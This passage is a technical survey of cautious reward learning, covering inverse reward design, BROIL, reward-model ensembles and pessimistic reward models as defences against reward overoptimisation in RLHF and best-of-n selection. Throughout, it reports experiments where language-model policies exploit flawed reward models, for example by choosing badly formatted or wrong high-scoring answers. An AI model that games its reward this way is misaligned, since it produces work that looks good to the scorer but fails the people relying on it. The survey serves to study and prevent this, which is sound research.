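*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions that people write by hand. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, and doesn't think to penalise lava. A robot that follows the function literally will drive through lava if that shortens the trip.

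Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function she wrote as evidence about what she wanted in the environment she had in mind. Every reward function in their model is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a route. Let $w$ be the true weights and $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote down. Let $\phi(\tilde w)$ be the average feature counts when a robot optimises $\tilde w$ in the training environment. The probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is then

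$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\kappa\, w^\top \phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\big(\kappa\, w^\top \phi(w')\big)},$$

where the sum covers all the weights she could have written, and a larger $\kappa$ means a more reliable designer. She is more likely to write a function if it produces behaviour in training that is good by her true standards. Multiplying by a prior over $w$ and rescaling gives the posterior.

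The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count is zero in $\phi(\tilde w)$ and in every $\phi(w')$. The true weight on lava therefore has no effect on this probability. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior.

The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together in training. If two sensors always agree about which cell is the target, only the sum of their weights affects the robot's behaviour, so the posterior does not determine how that sum is divided between them.

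The denominator takes a lot of computation, because each term requires working out how a robot would behave under a different reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In one, they used a random sample of the reward functions the designer could have written. In the other, they proceeded as if the designer had given $\kappa$ demonstrations of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces, and applied a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

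### Lavaland

A posterior protects the robot only if the planner uses its uncertainty. Maximising the average reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the mean weights. If the possible weights on lava are spread evenly around zero, their mean is zero, and the robot crosses lava as readily as neutral ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample weights from the posterior and give each cell the lowest reward that any sample assigns it.

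"Inverse Reward Design" tested this planner in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a ready-made feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed in training, but on some test cells one registered the target and the other registered grass.

Two harder versions had no lava feature. Each cell instead produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fitted a linear function of the 50 numbers to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise the three terrains and attached the rewards to its output.

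Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava with ready-made features and did about as well with the raw numbers. The classifier version was much harder for every method. A classifier with labels only for dirt, grass and target must assign one of them to lava, so on a map with several lava cells it is fairly likely to label at least one as the target.

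These experiments compared the cautious robot with one that optimised the designer's function literally. They did not include a robot that optimised the posterior mean, so they show the combined benefit of inference and caution, but not how much the caution added. The cautious robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

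### Why a worst case needs a reference point

The common-scale problem of reward ensembles arises here too. Adding a constant to every feature count shifts each candidate's scores by a different amount, which can reverse the choice of an agent that maximises the worst case. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut or a detour and has two candidate reward functions, A and B:

| | Shortcut under A | Shortcut under B | Detour under A | Detour under B | Better worst case |
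|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | detour |
| Shortcut set to zero | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 | shortcut |
| Detour set to zero | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | detour |

In every row, A scores the shortcut 3 points higher than the detour, and B scores the detour 1 point higher than the shortcut. Whichever route is used as the zero point looks safe, because no candidate can give it a negative score.

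Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. They set the value of the starting state to zero, set the value of the average feature counts from training to zero, or adjusted each candidate reward function for the total reward available on the map. The training average worked best. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is when the starting state is the reference.

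They also compared taking the worst case separately for each cell with taking it once for the whole route. The per-cell version was substantially more robust, which they suspect is because the number of samples was limited. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each of ten sampled reward functions has an independent 50% chance of penalising each terrain. There is a 99.7% chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one sample, but only a 74% chance that at least one sample penalises all three.

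### Mixing the average with the bad tail

A pure worst case can make an agent so cautious that it is useless. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning), therefore maximises a mixture of the average and the tail:

$$(1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[J_R(\pi)\big] + c\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J_R(\pi)\big].$$

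Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return if $R$ is the true reward function, and $c$ sets the weight on caution. (Brown and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $1-c$.)

The candidates can come from a prior or from demonstrations. With demonstrations, the probability of seeing action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa Q_R(s,a)}$, where $Q_R(s,a)$ is the return from taking that action and then acting optimally. A candidate becomes more probable if the demonstrator's actions are good choices under it.

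For $N$ equally likely candidates, Brown and colleagues find the best policy with a linear program. Let $u(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return under candidate $R_i$ is then $R_i^\top u$, and the program is

$$\max_{u,\,\eta,\,z}\;\; \frac{1-c}{N}\sum_i R_i^\top u \;+\; c\Big(\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i z_i\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_i \ge \eta - R_i^\top u,\quad z_i \ge 0,\quad u \ge 0,\quad \sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s \mid s',a')\,u(s',a').$$

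Each $z_i$ is the shortfall of candidate $i$ below the threshold $\eta$. The last constraint makes the visits to each state equal the starts there, $p_0(s)$, plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Dividing $u(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in that state. Solving a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

Brown and colleagues first tested a factory's decision about when to replace machine parts. A machine ages through four states, and the cost of leaving it alone is low on average but has a tail that grows longer as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and set $\alpha = 0.01$, so CVaR was the average over the 20 samples that were worst for the policy. The best policy never replaced parts when $c = 0$, but with $c = 1$ it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that.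 Intermediate values of $c$ reduced average return slightly and improved the tail substantially.

Choosing actions at random can be a sensible hedge when caution applies to the whole policy. Suppose two actions have independent costs, each of which is 10 with probability 10% and otherwise 0. Always taking the same action has an average cost of 10 in the worst 10% of cases. Taking each action half the time lowers this to 5.5, because the two costs are rarely both high, while the overall average stays at 1. An agent that scores each action cautiously on its own cannot find this hedge, because a mixture never scores higher than the better of its two actions.

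### Absolute return or return relative to a demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also studied a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The single demonstration reached the exit through white cells only and never visited the top right of the grid. The shortest path from there to the exit crosses red cells. They drew 2,000 candidates from the posterior and set $\alpha = 0.05$.

At $c = 1$, a policy that was cautious about its absolute return still took a shortcut through a red cell, while one that was cautious about its return *minus the demonstrator's* avoided red completely. The second policy began to cross red as $c$ fell.

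A smaller example shows why. Suppose the shortcut crosses one red cell and one white cell, while the detour, which the demonstrator took, crosses five white cells. The penalty per cell is 1 for white and 2 for red under candidate A, and 0.2 for white and 3 for red under candidate B.

| | Under A | Under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, absolute return | −3 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Detour, absolute return | −5 | −1 | −5 |
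| Shortcut, relative to demonstrator | 2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Detour, relative to demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When plans are judged by absolute return, the worst case is that white cells carry a large penalty, so a long walk over them looks risky. But the demonstrator walked over white cells too, so the penalty cancels when a plan's return is compared with the demonstrator's. The remaining risk comes from doing something the demonstrator did not do.

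With linear rewards, the relative return under weights $w$ is $w^\top(\mu_\pi - \mu_E)$, where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_E$ are the feature counts of the policy and the demonstrator. If both encounter a feature equally often, uncertainty about its weight does not affect the relative return. The agent can still outperform the demonstrator on features whose weights it knows well. Measuring risk relative to the demonstrator is therefore the more natural choice when developers already trust the demonstrator's policy, but it gives little protection if that policy is poor.

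Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with a method that maximises only the worst case and with one that ignores risk. BROIL did better both on average and in the tail. They calculated these figures from the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the result shows that the optimisation works but does not test whether the posterior is right.

### Control experiments with a known true reward

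The linear program requires a finite list of states and a known model of how actions lead from one to another. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed these requirements. At each round, they run the current policy, score the same episodes under every candidate, and find the threshold $\eta$. They then improve the policy by following the gradient of each candidate's return, with the weight

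$$p_i\Big((1-c) + \frac{c}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[J_i \le \eta]\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the candidate's probability, $J_i$ is the policy's return under it, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for candidates in the bad tail and 0 for the rest. The extra work is in scoring, and the agent needs no additional experience.

In one test, a simulated robot could cross grey ground on the way to its goal. Crossing was worth 5 points on average, but carried a 5% chance of losing 500. With low $c$, the robot went straight across. With high $c$, it took a longer path around nearly all of the grey ground. Training became unstable near $c = 1$, and the policy trained at $c = 1$ had a lower average and a worse tail than the one trained at $c = 0.8$.

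The most informative experiments learned the candidate reward functions from a few human preferences and measured performance by the true reward. In TrashBot, a robot was meant to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey border, but it had only three comparisons between demonstrations to learn from. In Reacher, a robot arm was meant to reach a target. It learned from five comparisons, none of which showed the arm entering a red region that sometimes lay in its way during later training and testing.

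| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in red region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and CVaR of the posterior | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |
| Mean of the same posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Caution about random outcomes only | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

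The first two rows differ only in whether the agent took the bad tail into account, and on both tasks the cautious agent did better by the true reward. It did better on Reacher for the same reason as on Lavaland. The weight on the red region could be anything from −1 to 1, but its mean happened to be positive, so an agent that maximised the mean reward entered the region.

In TrashBot, caution made the robot more active. The mean reward for being in the white area was about as high as for collecting rubbish, so the robot could score well by staying there. Some candidates penalised the white area, and under those the robot could score well only by collecting rubbish. Javed and colleagues used 20 candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, so the bad tail was the single worst candidate, which had a weight of only $c = 0.2$.

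The method also averaged 23.9 in the video game Boxing, where no other method that Javed and colleagues tested averaged more than 1.7. However, they reported the best value of $c$ for TrashBot and Boxing after trying several, and the best values, 0.2 and 0.7, were far apart. The Reacher results come from three training runs and vary widely between episodes. In a separate TrashBot comparison, the method collected 9.2 pieces of rubbish but spent 2.0 steps in the grey border, so the evidence that it avoids the border is weaker than the evidence that it collects rubbish.

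Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found much smaller benefits. They generated 100 random grids of 64 cells and gave each agent five short demonstrations, covering at most 25 cells. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100. With a nearly exact posterior, the policy that maximised the mean had a true return of 75.4, and the one that maximised CVaR over the worst 10% of candidates had 75.8, well within the margin of error. With their faster approximation of the posterior, maximising CVaR instead of the mean lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9 and hardly changed the tail.

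Caution helped most when the posterior was badly overconfident. An older approximation produced 90% intervals that contained the true reward in only 52% of cells. Maximising the mean under this posterior gave a true return of −22.2, worse than acting at random, while maximising the CVaR gave 36.7. This fits the Bayesian argument that a penalty is most useful when the posterior is wrong, although 36.7 is still a poor score.

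In the same experiment, a cautious agent would have rejected the policy that was truly best, because that policy crossed many cells that no demonstration had covered. Its average return under the worst 10% of candidates in the nearly exact posterior was −4.1, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy.

Bajgar and colleagues' approximation also works from the raw pixels of Atari games, which earlier Bayesian methods could not handle. Their Atari experiments tested how well the agent imitates an expert, but not cautious planning.

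### Asking the designer

An agent that knows what it is uncertain about can ask the user about it instead of avoiding it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Its user dislikes stopovers and overnight flights, but the best flight in training is a cheap, direct daytime one. A reward function that penalises only price and stopovers selects this flight, so she never notices that it fails to penalise overnight flights. To find out whether she minds them, the program asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that selects an overnight flight for $6 and one that selects a daytime flight for $8. Neither flight is the best available, but by choosing the second reward function she shows that she would pay at least $2 more to fly by day.

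The program selects the question with the largest expected information gain:

$$H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_R\big[H[\text{answer} \mid R]\big],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second term removes the unpredictability that would remain even if the program knew the true reward, so the difference counts only epistemic uncertainty. In simulations, small questions of this kind led to better choices in new environments than plain inverse reward design after about five answers.

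An agent cannot learn about features absent from its training environment by asking questions about that environment. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) therefore repeats the questions in batches of new environments and uses a cautious planner in the meantime. In a small grid world, the agent identified the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, or about 40 when each new batch introduced unfamiliar features. Early on, the cautious planner's routes had roughly half the reward variance of routes chosen to maximise the mean.

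Caution did not raise the average true reward in these experiments. While the agent was uncertain, the cautious planner often stayed near its starting point and earned much less than the other planner. It caught up only when the agent was almost sure of the true reward, and by then the other planner was also close to optimal. Caution reduced the risk of a bad outcome until the questions had removed the uncertainty. Both studies simulated the person's answers with a program that knew the true reward, which makes the questions look easier to answer than they would be for a real designer.

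### When the true reward is not among the candidates

In nearly all of these experiments, the true reward was one of the candidates or close to one. The agent in Reacher had two features, one for the target and one for the red region, and only had to learn their weights. TrashBot and Boxing had three features each. Researchers already knew what mattered in each task when they chose these features, and choosing the features is most of the work of specifying a reward.

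If no candidate includes a feature, they all give it zero weight, so caution fails, as it does when all the members of an ensemble share an error. In Lavaland, the robot could be cautious about lava without a lava feature only because lava produced unusual values of the raw numbers that the candidates did use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot saw only the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no linear reward function would describe what the designer wanted. They also assume that the designer's errors are independent, so a systematic bias would distort the posterior.

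Mindermann and colleagues tested a case of this kind. They made the true reward depend on combinations of features, but let the agent consider only weighted sums of single features. As it received more answers, the agent became nearly certain of the best of these wrong candidates and continued to perform badly in new environments. When they added the combinations to the candidates, the agent learned the reward well from the same simple questions, but they could do this only because they knew what was missing.

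## Experiments on language models

Researchers could list the relevant features in advance for grid worlds and simple control tasks, but a language model can write too many different answers for that. In experiments on language models, they therefore usually start with one reward model or a small ensemble, lower the scores that look uncertain, and compare the resulting policy with one trained on the original scores. Developers already limit reward hacking with a KL penalty or early stopping, so a cautious method should be compared with an ordinary method that has those protections.

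### Five reward models and a gold judge

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with ensembles, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. The gold reward was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, which labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. They then trained five smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same data with different random seeds. In a second version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

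With best-of-n at up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all gave gains of about this size, so much of the improvement came from combining five models. With noisy labels, the gold score fell late in the optimisation under the mean, but not under the more cautious minimum and variance penalty.

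Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, both cautious formulas reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. When the labels were noisy, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold if the policy maximised their mean, but only about 20% if the policy was penalised for variance.

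The gains persisted when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Using four reward models instead of three helped noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference.

The flipped labels are a mild kind of error because random mistakes average out with enough data. The experiment did not include a bias shared by the annotators.

Later results were less favourable to ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels, found that taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores was usually no better than taking the mean. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), Dai, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The policy still overoptimised when trained against ensembles of four, whether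 they used the variance penalty or the minimum. They suggest that the ensemble members all overrated the same unfamiliar answers, which became more common as training went on.

### What caution adds to averaging

When a cautious ensemble beats a single reward model, the gain may come from averaging or from caution. Banerjee and Gopalan tested a cautious method that does no averaging. They attached ten output heads to one frozen reward model with 2 billion parameters and trained each policy on the score $r_i$ of a single head. The heads' disagreement entered only through their standard deviation $\sigma$, which multiplied the KL penalty:

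$$r_i(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The penalty for raising an answer's probability is larger when the heads disagree about the answer's reward. If the probability has not changed, the penalty is zero, however uncertain the reward is.

Banerjee and Gopalan used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the policy and had it continue the openings of film reviews by at most ten tokens. They trained 40 cautious policies and compared them with policies trained with ordinary PPO, choosing $\beta$ so that both groups ended equally far from the reference policy. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the results. The average score was 0.19 for the reference policy, 0.22 for the cautious policies and 0.34 for the ordinary ones. The variance between policies was 0.012 for the cautious group and 0.06 for the ordinary one.

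Caution reduced the average gain by four-fifths but made the results more consistent. Whether that made the policies safer depends on what counts as a failure. If the scores in each group were normally distributed, caution would make small failures more common and large ones less severe. About 39% of the cautious policies would score below the reference policy's average, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones, but the worst 5% would average about −0.01 in the cautious group and −0.17 in the ordinary group.

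Under Banerjee and Gopalan's theorem, caution should not make a policy more likely to perform worse than the reference policy. But the theorem assumes a tighter limit on how far the cautious policy can move, and the experiment let both groups move equally far. The ordinary policies also improved on average as measured by the judge, so there was little reward hacking to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues used larger models and also human judgement. In their first experiment, the policy and reward model had 7 billion parameters each, and the gold model had 13 billion. They recorded the policy's answers every ten steps of ordinary PPO training. On both dialogue and summarisation datasets, the uncertainty estimated from the reward model's last layer rose as the gap between the learned and gold scores widened. On summaries, the disagreement among an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models did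 not rise steadily with the gap, and enlarging the ensemble to five models did not help.

The correlation between the gap and the uncertainty is weaker evidence than it looks, because both tend to grow during training. The distance from the reference policy also grows, so it would be correlated with the gap too. To show that an uncertainty estimate identifies overrated answers, researchers would have to compare answers from the same stage of training.

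When Zhang and colleagues trained on their adversarial objective, which applies caution to the whole policy, the gold score stayed high and the policy stayed close to its starting point. They then trained reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human judges compare the resulting policies. Each entry below gives the percentages of prompts on which the first method won and lost. Most of the rest were ties.

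| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Caution about each answer v. ordinary PPO | 33.5–27 | 50–30 |
| Caution about each answer v. penalised ensemble of three | 39.5–31 | 64–26 |
| Caution about the whole policy v. ordinary PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| Caution about the whole policy v. PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
| Caution about the whole policy v. penalised ensemble of five adapters | 65.5–19 | 84–16 |

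The fourth row is the most informative because in it, ordinary PPO also subtracts the reward of acceptable reference answers, as the whole-policy method does. The whole-policy method's advantage on summaries then shrinks from 75–18 to 55–39. With a fixed reward model, subtracting a reference answer's score cannot change which policy is best, because that score does not depend on the policy. But it can make training steadier, which may explain much of the original advantage.

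If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 55–39 would still occur in about one in ten samples of 100 summaries. The dialogue result, from 200 prompts, is in the same direction, so caution probably helped, but by much less than the comparison with ordinary PPO suggests.

### Doing without the KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages every large change to the policy, including good ones. If an agent could identify where its reward model is reliable, its policy could change much more in those directions. Two methods from 2025 try to make this possible, one by identifying the familiar region and the other by changing the reward model.

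Dai and colleagues mark out the region token by token. Their reward model keeps its original language-model output and learns to predict the next token in the answers from the preference dataset, as well as the reward. Let $q(a \mid s)$ be the predicted probability of token $a$ after the text $s$. During training, the agent estimates the value of each token as

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } q(a \mid s) > 0, \\[4pt] r_{\min}/(1-\gamma) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

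where $s'$ is the text after adding the token, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. The second line is what the agent would get by receiving the lowest reward forever, so an unsupported token looks at least as bad as any other choice. A neural network's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice "unsupported" has to mean below some small cut-off.

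Dai and colleagues prove that this rule doesn't change the values of supported tokens if a policy uses only those tokens. But a variance penalty changes the ranking of even familiar answers whenever the reward models disagree about them.

With the 8-billion-parameter gold model, the learned and gold scores both kept rising under this method at all three reward-model sizes. The method reached a higher gold score than every other method tested, including PPO with a KL penalty. Its gold score kept rising even at distances from the reference policy where runs with a KL penalty had begun to overoptimise.

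To test whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores, Dai and colleagues paired answers from training with the initial policy's answers to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with only supported tokens and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported tokens. Some of this difference may arise because unsupported tokens became more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to find answers that the reward model overrates.

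The method would probably miss some of the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Their preference data contained some lists, so the method would treat the tokens that begin a list as supported, and a policy could use lists far too often while choosing only supported tokens. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model, and that a new kind of prompt might have no supported answers.

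Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic. They start with an ordinary reward model and continue training it to minimise

$$J_r(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}) - J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + w\,L(r).$$

Here $J_r$ is a policy's average score under the reward model $r$, $\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}$ returns the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled answers, and $L(r)$ is the error in predicting the human comparisons. At each step, the procedure finds the answers that the current reward model scores highest and lowers their scores relative to reference answers. Lowering a high score increases $L(r)$ only if the comparisons support that score. A smaller weight $w$ gives a more pessimistic reward model. The method needs no separate uncertainty estimate.

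Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 billion parameters for both policy and reward. A language model with 32 billion parameters compared each policy's summaries with human ones. The starting policy won 25.6% of these comparisons, and PPO gave the following results:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from reference policy |
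|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO led to severe reward hacking with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. This is surprising because PPO moved the policy by 114 nats, while the pessimistic training had checked only the best of 64 samples, a shift of about 3.2 nats. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers only best-of-n policies, so it did not guarantee this result.

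On this task, however, pessimism could replace the KL penalty but was only slightly better. Pessimism alone beat the usual KL penalty by 0.6 percentage points, and combining the two gave a lower win rate than either alone.

The pessimistic reward model also did better with best-of-n, winning 39.2% of comparisons at $n = 64$, against 32.0% for the ordinary one. The ordinary model's win rate rose from 28.4% at $n = 16$ to 34.2% at $n = 128$, so there was no visible overoptimisation to prevent in this range. The pessimistic training therefore seems to have improved the ranking of fairly ordinary answers.

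The pessimistic reward had a larger advantage on a second task, in which the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A language model estimated the probability that each continuation was positive. The average was 98.3% with the pessimistic reward and no KL penalty, 91.8% for ordinary PPO with the penalty, and 95.0% for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model that scored the continuations had also supplied the preference labels. It measured only sentiment, so a policy with no KL penalty could have started producing odd but positive text without lowering its score.

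### Choosing among hundreds of samples

An answer key avoids some of these problems with judges. Yu and colleagues used one to test best-of-n on reasoning problems, with a method they call *caution*. It adapts a technique that exploring agents use to find novel situations. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical answers. On an unusual answer, it tends to make larger errors. With $T(x,y)$ for the features and $P(x,y)$ for the prediction, the cautious score is

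$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Yu and colleagues subtract this error from the reward, whereas an exploring agent would add it as a bonus. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled answers but no human labels.

Larger predictors had about half the error on typical answers but gave slightly lower accuracy in best-of-n, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unusual answers. The choice of features mattered more than the predictor's size. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features in the same set of tests.

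Yu and colleagues sampled answers from a language model with 3 billion parameters and scored them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks. "Best" in the table is the highest accuracy at any number of samples up to 512.

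| Selection by | GSM8K: best | GSM8K: at 512 | MATH-500: best | MATH-500: at 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best | BIG-Bench Hard: at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution kept accuracy at 81.1% with 512 samples, while ordinary best-of-n fell to 71.5%. Ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% with fewer samples, and the peak with caution was 3.3 points higher. Caution also made accuracy depend much less on the number of samples. At 512 samples, accuracy was 1.5 points below its peak with caution and 7.7 points below without it.

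Some of this gain came from formatting. The prompts told the model to put its final number after a particular marker, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out answers without it. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was a long solution that reached the wrong number and left out the marker. The penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer ranked first after the penalty was short, correct and properly formatted, and the reward model had ranked it 976th.

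The 1.7% score on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests a formatting problem. Many of the benchmark's questions have only a few possible answers, so random guessing would score much higher. The reward model was probably choosing answers that the grader could not match to the key, as well as answers with faulty reasoning. This is still reward hacking, but a simple format check might prevent part of it.

### When the reward model's score does harm

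On the two less familiar benchmarks, selecting answers by the penalty alone did better than selecting by the reward minus the penalty. The penalty alone selects the answer with the most typical features and ignores the reward model's score. On BIG-Bench Hard with 512 samples, including the score halved the accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%, because among so many candidates, high-scoring answers were more likely to be wrong.

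The predictor was also outside its training data, since it had been trained only on school mathematics. But it favoured typical answers, and a tendency to favour plain, well-formed answers may carry over to new subjects better than a reward model's estimates of quality.

A larger penalty on unfamiliar prompts would not necessarily solve this problem. Uncertainty that comes from the prompt lowers the scores of all candidate answers equally, so the agent may follow the reward model's ranking as closely as before, even when uncertainty about the whole subject is high.

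An agent would instead have to give the reward less weight when the prompt is unfamiliar. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy does this by relying mostly on the prior when the estimates are noisy. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the penalty on atypical answers could have served as that prior. Combining the reward with the penalty worked best on GSM8K, and the penalty alone worked best on the other two benchmarks, but a developer without an answer key would not have known which to use.

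### Settings chosen with the judge in view

Several of these experiments used the judge both to choose settings and to measure results. Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL weight that led to the highest final gold score, and they reported best-of-n results for the penalty weight that performed best. This treats the methods fairly with respect to the KL weight, but it shows how each performs when the developer can easily measure the true reward and so has less need for caution.

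Methods that work over a wide range of settings are therefore more useful than their best results alone indicate. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable penalty weights worked well. At 512 samples, Yu and colleagues' cautious score was nearly as accurate as at its best on GSM8K, but on BIG-Bench Hard its accuracy had fallen from 18.5% to 11.0%. Banerjee and Gopalan matched their two groups by distance from the reference policy, which can be measured without a judge.

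A judge can also be too closely related to the reward model, as in all the gold-model experiments, where the judge supplied the training labels. Some of the same researchers worked on both Banerjee and Gopalan's judge and their preference data, and the two may share some comparisons. Yu and colleagues' answer key and the human judges in Zhang and colleagues' study are more independent. With these judges, caution still had a modest advantage over the strongest ordinary method.

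The policies in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues suggest testing models of around 70 billion next. The effect of scale is hard to predict, because a more capable policy might find errors in the reward model that a small one never reaches, while a larger reward model might have fewer errors. Each experiment also scored a single answer to a single prompt. An agent that runs programs or browses the web can take a series of steps that each look ordinary but lead to a situation unlike anything in the preference data, and a penalty on individual answers may not detect this.

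### Toxic text and jailbreaks

A policy that avoids reward hacking can still cause harm. Its true reward can improve steadily while it gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, and failures that rare hardly change an average gold score or win rate.

An ensemble used for cautious training may also be poor at judging safety. Banerjee and Gopalan tested their ten-headed reward model on a public benchmark of answer pairs. It chose the better answer in 95.6% of ordinary chat pairs and 81.8% of reasoning pairs, but in only 55.9% of safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another reward model of similar size scored 80.0% on safety. All ten heads used the same frozen features, so disagreement among them may not identify unsafe answers either.

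Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024) targeted rare harmful outputs in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* by maximising CVaR over the returns of generated texts, which concentrated training on the texts with the lowest scores. In their experiments on toxicity and sentiment, the risk-averse policies avoided toxic output better than ordinarily trained ones and could still perform the original task. The method addresses risk from chance outcomes, not from errors in the reward, so it does not help when the scorer fails to recognise a toxic text.

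*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies a different problem, in which annotators apply different standards. Some comparisons in the data rewarded helpfulness and others rewarded harmlessness, but the reward model's input did not show which standard applied. An ordinary reward model blends the two standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, and used a low quantile of that distribution.

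Suppose a user tries to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. A full explanation scores 4 by the standard of helpfulness and −2 by the standard of harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 and 1 respectively. If the two standards are equally common, the explanation has the higher mean, 1 against 0.5. At the 10% quantile, however, the explanation scores −2 and the refusal scores 0, so a cautious agent refuses.

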